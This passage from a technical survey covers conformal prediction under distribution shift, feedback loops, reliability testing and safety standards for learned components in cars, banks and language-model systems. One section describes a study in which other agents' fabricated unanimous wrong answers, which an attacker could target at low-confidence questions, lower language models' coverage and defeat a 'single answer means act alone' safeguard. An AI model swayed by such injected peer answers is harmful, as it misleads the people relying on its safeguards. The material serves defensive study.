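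Barber and colleagues tested this on records of electricity use in Australia. Over a long stretch of the data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target, while that of the weighted version stayed close to it.

### Reweighting and shift detectors

If engineers know how the mix of inputs has changed, they can correct for it by weighting each held-out case by its probability under the new conditions divided by its probability under the old ones. When the handwritten share rises from 10% to 20%, each handwritten invoice gets a weight of 2 and each printed one a weight of 8/9. In the company's test of 2,000 invoices, the reader misread 16 handwritten and 4 printed ones. Reweighting raises the estimated error rate from 1% to about 1.8%.

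*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) explains that reweighting requires an accurate ratio and an unchanged relation between inputs and correct answers. For example, the handwriting must not have become harder to read. Reweighting also can't help with a layout that never occurs in the held-out data, because there are no examples of it to give more weight to. Barber and colleagues add that even when nothing has changed, a wrong ratio can invalidate the guarantee, whereas their fixed weights preserve it.

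Other methods try to detect a shift. Barber and colleagues mention tests that use conformal scores to check exchangeability as the data arrive. One way to build such a test is through betting. A program starts with €1 and multiplies its capital by 1.9 whenever a new case's score falls in the highest tenth and by 0.9 otherwise. If the data are exchangeable, each new score has a 10% chance of falling in that tenth. The bet is then fair, because 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, so the chance that the capital ever reaches €100 is at most 1%. If a shift puts 30% of scores in the highest tenth just as the betting starts, the capital typically reaches €100 after about 40 cases.

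The test needs the correct answer for each of those cases. An alarm also doesn't make the error bound valid again, so the company still has to collect and label new invoices.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès proposed a method that adjusts continuously, much as a thermostat does. Their adaptive conformal inference doesn't keep the permitted share of misses fixed at α. It uses a working value $\alpha_t$, which it updates after every case:

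$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$$

The error $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

The long-run share of misses approaches α for any sequence of data, even one chosen by an opponent. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the set contains every possible answer and can't miss, so $\alpha_t$ rises again. If $\alpha_t$ goes above 1, the set is empty and always misses, so $\alpha_t$ falls. $\alpha_t$ therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. The updates over T cases add up to γ times the difference between Tα and the number of misses, so this difference is bounded too. With the values above, the number of misses never differs from 10% of the cases by more than 181.

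An extra 181 misses hardly matter over a million cases, but over 1,000 cases they would raise the total from 100 to 281. The table shows how the step size affects this, starting from $\alpha_t$ = 0.1.

| Step size γ | Misses in a row before the set contains everything | Cases until the average is certain to be within 1 point of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 112 | 90,100 |
| 0.005 | 23 | 18,100 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 1,900 |

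With a large step size, the method adapts faster but the sets fluctuate. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row are followed by about eight sets that contain every possible answer. If those sets describe where a pedestrian might be, the car has no safe route. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) lists several later methods that address the choice of step size. According to *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), the theory suggests larger steps where the best value of $\alpha_t$ varies more, but engineers usually don't know in advance how much it will vary.

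Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily price fluctuations of 12 stocks, with γ = 0.005. They presented four on which a fixed α clearly failed. For one of these, the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the fixed method failed to cover the fluctuations during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage stayed close to 90% over two-year windows for all 12 stocks.

Long-run average coverage is a weak guarantee for a car. A system that predicts "anywhere" nine times out of ten and "nowhere" the tenth time also has exactly 90% coverage. More realistically, a car's prediction sets could be right all summer and then miss repeatedly in the first snow. The method enlarges the sets only after misses occur, and by then the car may have hit someone.

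Two papers from 2026 try to repair this. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, object that the standard rule reacts in the same way to a near miss and a catastrophe. They replace $\mathrm{err}_t$ with

$$\mathrm{err}_t\,(1+\beta c_t)$$

where $c_t$ is the cost of breaking a safety limit, on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets how much the cost matters. With β = 10 and γ = 0.005, a harmless miss still lowers the working value by 0.0045, but the worst possible violation lowers it by 0.0545. Since the long-run average of the new quantity is α, at most 10% of predictions miss, and the average cost of those misses is at most α/β, or 1% of the maximum. In their experiments, both violations and costs were lower than with the standard rule. However, both limits are still long-run averages, and the stronger reaction still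 comes after the harm.

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee that covers a whole drive with a chosen probability, rather than an average over time. The car measures a condition such as traffic density, and a generative model produces artificial pedestrian paths for that condition. The method calibrates the car's margin on these paths and adds a further margin for differences between the model and reality. The guarantee depends on knowing how far the generated paths can be from real ones, and the researchers tested the method only in a simulator.

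### A loan rule that changes its own data

All these methods treat change as something that comes from outside the system. Mahrous and Di Pietro study changes that the system causes, using a bank as their example. The bank gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and grants a loan if the score is at least θ. The loan may provide money that prevents a default, or add debt that causes one. If the bank moves θ, it changes who gets loans and the repayment data it later learns from.

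Let λ be the size of a loan's effect on the probability of default. Moving the threshold from θ to θ′ affects only applicants with scores between the two. If scores have a density of at most B, these applicants make up at most a share B|θ − θ′| of the total, so

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(D(\theta),D(\theta')\big)\le \lambda B\,|\theta-\theta'|$$

where D(θ) is the distribution of data under threshold θ. The factor λB is the sensitivity L, the most that the data can change per unit of change in the rule. With λ = 0.2 and B = 2, L is 0.4, and lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.55 changes the data by at most 0.02.

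If the bank keeps retraining its rule on new data, the rule may settle at an equilibrium, where retraining on the data it produces leaves it unchanged. Mahrous and Di Pietro ask how much data the bank needs for a valid guarantee at that point. The answer depends on how strongly the feedback amplifies small errors. Imagine that the bank forecasts a default rate and charges more interest when the forecast is higher, which causes more defaults. The actual rate is a + Lθ, where θ is now the forecast and a is the rate the bank would see with a forecast of 0. The forecast is stable when it equals the actual rate:

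$$\theta^*=\frac{a}{1-L}$$

With L = 0.9, an a of 1% leads to an equilibrium of 10%, and an a of 1.1% leads to 11%. To know the equilibrium to within 1 point, the bank has to know a to within 0.1 points. Ten times the precision takes 100 times the data. In general, the amount of data grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², up to logarithmic factors:

| Sensitivity L | Amplification of a small error | Data needed, relative to no feedback |
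|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 |

No method can improve on this rate in the worst case. Mahrous and Di Pietro reach it by retraining repeatedly, if the training problem is mathematically well behaved. Their more general method may need data in proportion to 1/(1 − L)³, which is a factor of 1,000 at L = 0.9.

Once L reaches 1, no amount of data is enough to guarantee useful sets in every environment. The proof compares two environments, one where the actual default rate is always a tiny amount ε above the forecast and one where it is always ε below. Each retraining moves the forecast a little further in the same direction, until almost everyone defaults in the first environment and almost no one does in the second. At equilibrium, the only useful set with 90% coverage is "default" in the first and "repay" in the second. But under any one forecast,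 the two default rates differ by at most 2ε. If ε is one in a million, 10,000 loans would on average show a difference of at most 0.02 defaults. The bank can't tell which environment it is in, so it has to report both outcomes every time or risk being almost always wrong.

The proof doesn't show that every system with L of at least 1 fails, and its two environments are extreme. With an ε of one in a million, a forecast that starts at 50% needs about 500,000 rounds of retraining to reach equilibrium, which is more than any bank will carry out.

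L also depends on the units. If the bank scored applicants from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, L would be 100 times smaller for the same loans. Comparing L with 1 makes sense only if retraining doesn't move the rule further than the data moved. Mahrous and Di Pietro therefore multiply L by a factor for how strongly retraining responds to new data in their faster method, and require the product to be below 1.

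Below the limit, the bank can use a rule, collect the outcomes, retrain, and repeat until the rule nearly stops changing. It then fixes the rule and calibrates on outcomes collected under it. If the final rule is a distance d from equilibrium, the sets lose at most L × d of coverage at equilibrium.

In simulations with L up to 0.7, the number of cases needed to get within 2 points of the target was roughly 107/(1 − L)² + 97, or about 200 without feedback (L = 0) and 1,300 at L = 0.7. Mahrous and Di Pietro also used real credit records with simulated applicants who adjusted their data to get a better result. As applicants adjusted more, the coverage of sets calibrated on the old records fell well below 90%. Retraining and recalibrating kept coverage close to 90% but made the ranges considerably wider.

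If L is too high, Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend limiting how strongly the prediction affects decisions. In the interest rate example, the bank could cap the surcharge for a high forecast.

### A car and a pedestrian who react to each other

A car's conformal margin becomes unreliable when pedestrians react to the car's driving, for instance by stepping back when it approaches quickly. The margin affects the car's plan, the plan affects the pedestrian, and the pedestrian's behaviour determines how large the margin has to be. If the car recalibrates the margin and then changes its plan, the margin is valid only for the previous plan.

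Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues deal with this by making gradual changes and adding a margin for each one. Their method uses a number κ. If the margin changes by 1 metre, the car's plan changes in response, and the pedestrian's path then shifts by at most κ metres. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a margin r that is large enough to be safe.
2. Drive the resulting plan many times, record how the pedestrians walk, and compute the margin q that this plan needed.
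3. Choose the smallest new margin r′ for which r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|. The last term allows for the pedestrians' reaction to the next plan.
4. Compute a new plan with margin r′ and return to step 2.

If κ is below 1, step 3 has a direct solution:

$$r'=\begin{cases}\dfrac{q+\kappa r}{1+\kappa} & \text{if } q\le r\\[2ex] \dfrac{q-\kappa r}{1-\kappa} & \text{if } q>r\end{cases}$$

Suppose the car started with a margin of 2 metres, the recorded paths needed only 1 metre, and κ is 0.25. The new margin is (1 + 0.5)/1.25 = 1.2 metres. This is 0.8 metres smaller than the old margin, so the pedestrian's path can shift by at most 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 metres. The new plan therefore needs at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 metres, which the new margin covers. If the car had cut its margin straight to 1 metre, the new plan could have needed up to 1.25 metres.

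The added margin keeps each round safe with the chosen probability, whether or not the margins settle. They will settle if κ is below 1/3 and the car collects enough data. Let r* be the margin that is exactly large enough for the plan it produces. Apart from sampling error, each round multiplies the distance from r* by at most 2κ/(1 − κ). The numerator is 2κ because the pedestrian's reaction and the correction for it each contribute one κ. With κ = 0.25 the factor is 2/3, so the distance shrinks by at least a third each round. With κ = 0.6 the factor is 3, and the theorem does not guarantee that the margins settle.

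In the first experiment, a simulated car passed a pedestrian who moved away from it. By design, the predictor ignored this reaction. Each round had 1,000 runs and a target of 90%. With the added margin, the safety margin shrank from its large starting value to about 0.78 and stayed there, and the pedestrian stayed within it about as often as the target required. When the car recalibrated without the added margin, the pedestrian was almost never within the safety margin in the early rounds, although this improved once the safety margin had settled. Methods that calibrated only once used a safety margin of about 0.54 and produced more efficient routes, but the pedestrian was almost never within that margin either. Leaving the safety margin doesn't necessarily lead to a collision.

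In the second experiment, a simulated drone flew among five others. Its margin fell from 8 metres to about 1 metre, and it made better progress towards its goal. The margin settled even though the researchers used κ = 0.6, which is above the limit for guaranteed convergence. The test is weak evidence for the method's safety, because all the methods it was compared with also avoided every collision. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves and hardly reacted to changes in the first drone's plan.

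The guarantee holds with 95% confidence for each round. By the additive rule, this gives no assurance that every margin in a series of 20 rounds is valid. For 95% confidence in the whole series, each round needs 99.75% confidence, which requires somewhat larger margins or more runs.

A more serious difficulty is that κ has to be a true upper limit on how strongly people react. Engineers can calculate κ for a simulated pedestrian whose rules they wrote, but they would have to estimate it for real pedestrians. The reaction of one person who runs when the car slows down could exceed that estimate.

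The same circle can arise without any other people. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that rely on a learned model of the machine they control. The margin for the model's errors affects how the controller acts, and its actions affect which errors occur. In one example, the machine has to keep a position x at 0 or above. The model predicts that a positive command raises x, but it actually lowers x. Engineers calibrate the margin with a simple controller that always sends the same negative command, so x rises and every run is safe. They then use this margin in a barrier-function guard. Near x = 0, the guard sends a large positive command, which pushes the machine out of the safe region. A larger margin makes that command even larger. The proposed remedy is again to recalibrate after every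 change and to add a margin for the next change.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Adaptive conformal inference and repeated retraining both require the outcome of each decision. Many systems receive outcomes for only some cases, and their own decisions determine which ones. For example, a bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. If it raises its approval threshold after a few bad months, it never learns whether the people it now rejects would have repaid, so it may keep the threshold too high for years.

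*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) studies a language model that either answers or says it doesn't know. Users rate only the answers they receive. The system chooses at random among 1,000 confidence thresholds and gradually favours those that work better. One rating provides information about many thresholds. If the model answers with a confidence of 0.8 and the user marks the answer wrong, every threshold up to 0.8 would have allowed the same error.

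In one test, GPT-5.4 received 15,000 questions from a simulated user and could decline to answer, with a target error rate of 10%. About 11% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 19% when it answered everything. The proven guarantee is much looser. It allows extra errors on a share of the questions that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T for T questions. After 15,000 questions that share is still about 11%, so an error rate of 20% would be consistent with the guarantee.

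The limit also applies only to the error rate averaged over all questions. When Lee and colleagues mixed an easy set with a hard one, again with a 10% target, the error rate was 5% to 7% on the easy questions and 16% to 21% on the hard ones.

The invoice company has the opposite problem from the bank. Its clerk checks only the doubtful invoices and the reader posts the rest unchecked, so the clerk's results won't reveal when the reader starts to make confident mistakes. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) analyse this situation in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, where a system can either act on a case or find out the correct answer, but not both. They suggest requesting the correct answer for a small random share of cases, whatever the system's confidence. This random sample shows how every possible threshold would have performed, including on cases where the system would have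 acted alone.

For T cases, the method obtains the correct label for a share of $T^{-1/3}$, and average coverage falls short of the chosen level by at most an amount that also shrinks like $T^{-1/3}$. Skalse and colleagues tested it on a classifier that sorts requests to a language model by type of risk. With 8,584 requests, it used the correct label in about 5% of cases. Its prediction sets were only slightly larger than those of adaptive conformal inference, which used every label. As in the previous study, the proven lower limit on coverage was loose, at about 23 points below the chosen level.

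Random checks take a long time to support a strict bound. If the company checks 5% of the 7,500 invoices it posts each month and all 375 are right, it can claim an error rate of at most 0.8% at 95% confidence. To show that it is within its budget of 10 wrong entries a month, or about 0.13%, it would need six months of checks without an error, and conditions may well have changed by then.

### Agents that adopt each other's answers

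When several language models work together, each can become part of the conditions the others face. Engineers often calibrate a model on questions it answers alone, then use it in a system where it reads other agents' answers first. Hu and Su (2026) tested how this mismatch affects conformal sets in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*.

One study tested four small open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered alone, and these answers determined a threshold for 90% coverage. The models then saw the same questions with an invented conversation in which other agents gave their answers in six short messages.

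| What the models saw | Coverage |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 90.0% |
| Other agents all giving the right answer | 94.1% |
| Other agents giving mixed answers | 94.2% |
| Other agents all giving the same wrong answer | 73.9% |

Average coverage in a working system therefore depends on how often the other agents are wrong on the same questions. If they were all wrong on 5% of questions and all right on the rest, and their errors were unrelated to the questions' difficulty, average coverage would be about 93%. An engineer who monitored only the average would not notice a problem.

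Coverage falls most on questions the models were already unsure about. Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities and examined the questions on which confidence in the right answer was just high enough for the set to include it. Unanimous wrong answers lowered coverage on these questions from 87% to 47%. An attacker could find similar questions without knowing the correct answers, by choosing the 10% with the lowest reported confidence. Coverage on those questions fell from 92% to 52%, while coverage over all questions fell only from 90% to 86%.

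The wrong answers can also disable a safeguard. Some systems, like the robots that use KnowNo, act without asking for help only if the set contains a single answer. When the other agents turned the combined models' right answer into a wrong one, the set contained only that wrong answer in 12% of cases, so such a system would have acted on it. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model in the study and the most confident when answering alone, the figure was 71%.

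Reweighting doesn't help here. The model now scores the answers differently, but the questions are the same as before, so every held-out question gets a weight of 1. Including the conversation in the input wouldn't solve this, because an attacker can alter the conversation at will, so it has no fixed probability from which to compute a ratio.

Recalibrating with the wrong answers present restored 90% coverage, but the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. The system acted alone on under 4% of questions, compared with 45% without any pressure. The engineers would also have to know in advance what kind of pressure to calibrate for.

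The study used invented conversations and mostly small models from 2024, so the size of the effect in current systems is unknown. The effect varied widely among the models tested. With a separate threshold for each model, coverage under unanimous wrong answers was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B and 90% for Gemma-2-9B, although the two had been about equally confident when answering alone. How often a model abandoned a right answer under pressure predicted lost coverage much better than its confidence or accuracy did. Hu and Su suggest measuring this before choosing a model. They also advise against letting a system whose agents can read each other's answers act alone just because a set contains a single answer.

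## What testing, field data and safety standards can establish

The invoice company needs about 2,250 correct random checks in a row to show that its reader meets the failure budget. Cars and aircraft have far lower failure limits, so they need proportionally more testing.

### The 3/p rule

To claim with 95% confidence that a component fails with probability below p on each independent trial, engineers can solve the Clopper-Pearson bound for n, the number of failure-free trials they need:

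$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\gtrsim\frac{\ln 20}{p}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 4.7/p, and two raise it to 6.3/p. A component's true failure rate has to be well below p for it to pass reliably. Even at a tenth of p, the component has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3/p trials.

IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. It limits failures per demand for functions that rarely act, such as an emergency shutdown, and failures per hour for functions that work continuously. The table applies the 3/p rule to both.

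| Level | Failures per demand, below | Failure-free demands needed | Failures per hour, below | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million (340 years) |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million (34,000 years) |

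Engineers could realistically test a shutdown function 3,000 times. For a function that works continuously, even the lowest safety level requires 34 years of testing on one machine, or four months on a hundred.

### One failure in a billion hours

The FAA limits catastrophic conditions to about one occurrence per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that a system meets this limit would take 3 billion failure-free hours, which is 342,000 years on one machine or 342 years on a thousand machines.

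Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

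They also examined whether engineers could extrapolate from how software improves as programmers fix it. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability fell from 98% per input after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For five other programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

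Slow systems are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average testing time before a failure drops to 1.3 years. This exception doesn't cover flight controllers, which receive at least ten inputs a second. Butler and Finelli also rejected multiplying the failure rates of separately written versions, because no experiment could confirm that the versions fail independently at such low rates.

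Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in 1993 by asking what a failure-free record implies about the future. Suppose an engineer initially considers all failure rates equally plausible. If the system then runs for $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours without one is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has only an even chance of doing so for another thousand. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood writes that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

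All four researchers were writing about conventional software, but these calculations use only the inputs and the failures, so they apply equally to a neural network. The calculations don't show that a system is unsafe. An aircraft controller may well fail less than once in a billion hours, but testing alone can't prove that it does.

### What driverless miles show

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock applied this arithmetic to automated driving in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

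Ten years later, Waymo has almost reached the first figure of 275 million miles. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. However, the 275 million miles must include no deaths, and one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Waymo says it has not driven enough to compare fatal crashes separately.

Less severe crashes are more common, so they provide evidence sooner. The company's comparison with human drivers in the same areas gives these rates per million miles:

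| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row corresponds to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Even with so few events, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 0.029 per million miles, a seventh of the human benchmark, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

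A poor comparison could exaggerate it, though. Waymo adjusts the human benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but lacks the data to adjust for time of day. It leaves freeways out of the comparison, and none of the cities gets much snow. It uses police reports to judge whether a crash was serious and classes the crash as unknown when it can't get a report, so the true number of serious crashes could be higher than 3.

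The improvement is also uneven. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo's cars had 15. For rear-end crashes, the numbers were 169 and 88, a reduction of only 48%. *Rise of the machines*, a study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front at a rate 91% below that of human drivers, while their rate of being hit from behind was 40% lower.

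The institute's researchers independently analyzed federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that they first had to make the reports comparable, because companies had to report scrapes that a human driver would ignore. They judged that only 22% of 736 crashes involving automated cars from all companies were serious enough for a person to call the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers.

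Waymo's rate was lower than that of human drivers by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, it was 4% higher, but the sample was small. The researchers could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo published its driverless mileage.

### Rare events and prior evidence

Engineers can reduce testing by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose a child runs into the road from behind a parked car on one trip in 100,000. Engineers would need about 300 million trips on real roads to show that such encounters lead to a collision on at most one trip in 100 million. A simulator can start every run with the child entering the road. After 3,000 runs without a collision, engineers can claim that the car fails in at most 0.1% of such encounters. Multiplying that rate by the frequency of the encounter gives the same limit of one collision in 100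 million trips.

Importance sampling extends this idea to a whole range of scenarios. The simulator picks dangerous scenarios more often than they occur on the road, and engineers correct for this when they count the failures:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{fail}(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

Here P(x) is the probability of scenario x on the road, Q(x) is its probability in the simulator, and fail(x) is 1 if the car fails and 0 otherwise. A failure in a scenario that is 1,000 times more likely in the simulator than on the road counts as a thousandth of a failure.

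The result depends on knowing how often each scenario occurs. If children run into the road five times as often as the engineers assumed, the limit in the example is five times too low. The simulated cameras and brakes also have to behave like real ones, and the calculation leaves out any danger missing from the simulator.

Another way to need fewer tests is to use what engineers already know about the component. Suppose evidence from its development makes them 80% sure that its failure rate is at most 0.02%, and they have to show that it is below 0.1%. An ordinary Bayesian calculation would require a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody could justify. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the 80% and assumes the least favourable distribution consistent with it. That distribution gives an 80% probability to a failure rate of exactly 0.02% and 20% to a rate just above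 0.1%. After n trials without a failure, the probability that the rate is no higher than p is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

where θ is the initial 80%, ε is 0.02% and p is 0.1%. It takes about 1,950 trials for this to reach 95%, compared with 3,000 under the 3/p rule. The 95% now has a different meaning, because it is a degree of belief about this component rather than the confidence level of a test.

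The number of trials needed depends heavily on the initial belief. If the engineers start 90% sure, they need only about 930, so an overoptimistic judgement can replace a lot of testing. A failure can also invalidate the argument. In the least favourable case, the engineers' 80% probability is all assigned to a failure rate of zero, which one failure disproves. To draw any conclusion after a failure, they have to assume a minimum failure rate above zero.

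### Separate estimates for each situation

*CUBICS*, published in August 2026, collects evidence separately for each combination of operating conditions, such as fog at dawn. This approach resembles the uncertainty wrappers described earlier, but its estimates keep changing as field data arrive. The learned component can gather these data in shadow mode, where it processes real inputs without controlling anything.

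For each situation, the method records r successes and s failures and turns them into three numbers that add up to 1:

$$\text{belief}=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad \text{disbelief}=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad \text{uncertainty}=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

Uncertainty is 1 with no data and shrinks as evidence accumulates. The estimated success rate is the belief plus a share of the uncertainty, normally half. If the car cannot identify its situation, the method divides the evidence between the possible situations. If there is an 80% chance that a failure occurred in rain and a 20% chance that it occurred in dry weather, the method adds 0.8 failures to the rain record and 0.2 to the dry-weather record.

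The researchers tested the method on YOLOv12, a network that finds objects in images, using 10,000 road images from the BDD100K collection. The table shows how many of the people in the images YOLOv12 detected.

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
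| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled rate hides the problem in fog because fewer than one person in a thousand appeared in those conditions. *CUBICS* treats the fog result mainly as a sign that more testing is necessary. Yet the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for 5 detections out of 22 runs from about 8% to 45%, well below the pooled rate. The detector is therefore worse in fog if the misses are independent, but the evidence is weaker if many of the 22 people came from a few images.

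The detection rates, which look alarming for a car, include distant and partly hidden people. The method counts missing someone far away the same as missing someone directly in front of the car, so the rates can't be used as estimates of collision risk.

To get an overall estimate, the method weights each situation by how often it occurs. For people, this gave the same 65.3% as pooling, but with 21 times the uncertainty, partly because the frequency of each situation is also an estimate. Separate records also let engineers adjust the overall estimate for a new location. If fog at dawn or dusk made up 10% of cases, the overall detection rate would fall to about 61%.

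Dividing the data by condition can leave too little evidence for each situation. Ten conditions with three possible values each produce 59,049 situations, most with little or no evidence. In one case, the data included a single truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The method gave a success rate of 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67, an estimate that comes almost entirely from the starting assumption. The method also never discounts old evidence, so its reported confidence can stay high after performance has changed, and it provides no estimate for unlisted conditions.

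### Evidence after an update

A failure rate measured on one version of a component doesn't automatically apply to the next. Retraining can change all of a network's parameters, including those that affect cases it used to get right. For language-model agents, Pan and colleagues give the same warning about changes to prompts, policies, tools and workflows. They recommend documenting each change and retesting every part it affects.

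Field data lose much of their value under this rule. To show that a new version of a driverless car has fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, a company would have to drive it about 14 million miles without one. To show the same for deaths, it would again need 275 million miles without one. Waymo combines the miles of all its software versions because dividing them would weaken the statistics. If a new version drove 10 million miles and was only as safe as a human driver, it would add about two serious-injury crashes, and the combined rate would still be more than 90% below the human benchmark.

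Engineers can sometimes carry evidence over by comparing the two versions. The new version can only be wrong where the old one was wrong or where the two disagree, so

$$P(\text{new wrong})\le P(\text{old wrong})+P(\text{new and old disagree})$$

Suppose 3,000 checks with no errors have shown, with 95% confidence, that the invoice reader's error rate is at most 0.1%. The company then runs 30,000 other invoices through the old and new versions, and they agree every time. This shows, also with 95% confidence, that the disagreement rate is at most 0.01%. The new version's error rate is therefore at most 0.11%, with 90% confidence because both bounds have to hold. Nobody has to look up the correct answers for the 30,000 invoices, but if the versions disagree on 1% of them, the limit becomes too high to be useful.

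Testing a new version on recorded data works less well for a car. If the new version brakes earlier, a pedestrian may react differently, and a recording of the old version's drive doesn't show what would have happened.

### What standards and law require

Safety standards mostly treat hardware and software differently. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, which at its strictest level must number fewer than one per 100 million hours. For software, it covers only systematic errors, which have a definite cause that engineers can remove by changing the design, so it prescribes development and testing methods instead of a failure rate. IEC 61508 also prescribes methods for software at each safety level, although it describes how statistics can support the use of existing programs. Its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at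 any safety level above the lowest.

In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) argue that such software standards, in their current form, do not fit machine learning. The group included engineers from Airbus, Renault and Thales. They point out that learned components have both random and systematic errors. One source of random error is that the result of training depends on which examples happen to be in the data.

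Newer documents address this gap without setting a general failure rate for learned components:

- ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts existing vehicle safety standards to AI. It covers safety requirements, data quality, testing and the evidence for an overall safety argument.
- ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, describes ways to use AI inside a safety function and ways to protect AI-controlled equipment with conventional safety functions. ISO and IEC then began work on a specification, number 22440, to turn this advice into requirements.
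- The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance of March 2024 covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. Applicants have to provide numerical bounds on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on its training data. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on more formal specifications.

The bounds in the aviation guidance can be hard to supply. Delseny and colleagues note that most theoretical bounds of this kind are too loose to explain why large networks work so well. Held-out data usually give a tighter bound.

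Article 15 of the EU AI Act of 2024 applies to high-risk AI systems, which include AI safety components in many regulated products. Providers have to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life and state its accuracy in the instructions for use. The article sets no numerical threshold and doesn't require a confidence level. It lists backup plans and redundancy as ways to achieve robustness.

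The article also covers feedback loops. If a system continues to learn after its release, the provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs. The clause doesn't cover every case in the previous section, because a bank's fixed loan rule can change its own data without further learning. The Act's requirements for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a postponement.

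### Whether a failure probability counts as safety evidence

Engineers disagree about whether a measured failure probability for a learned component belongs in a safety argument. The disagreement comes partly from an older dispute over whether conventional software has a failure rate. Butler and Finelli think it does, but they argue that nobody can measure the rate when the requirement is extremely strict.

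The case for using probabilities is stronger for learned components in one respect. Bensalem and colleagues show that a network's error rate, weighted by how often each input occurs in use, is the same quantity as the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508. The usual alternative is to rely on a rigorous development process, which can support the belief that a conventional program has no serious faults. They explain that this belief is hardly plausible for neural networks because their failures are so easy to find. A safety argument without a failure rate would then have little to replace that belief.

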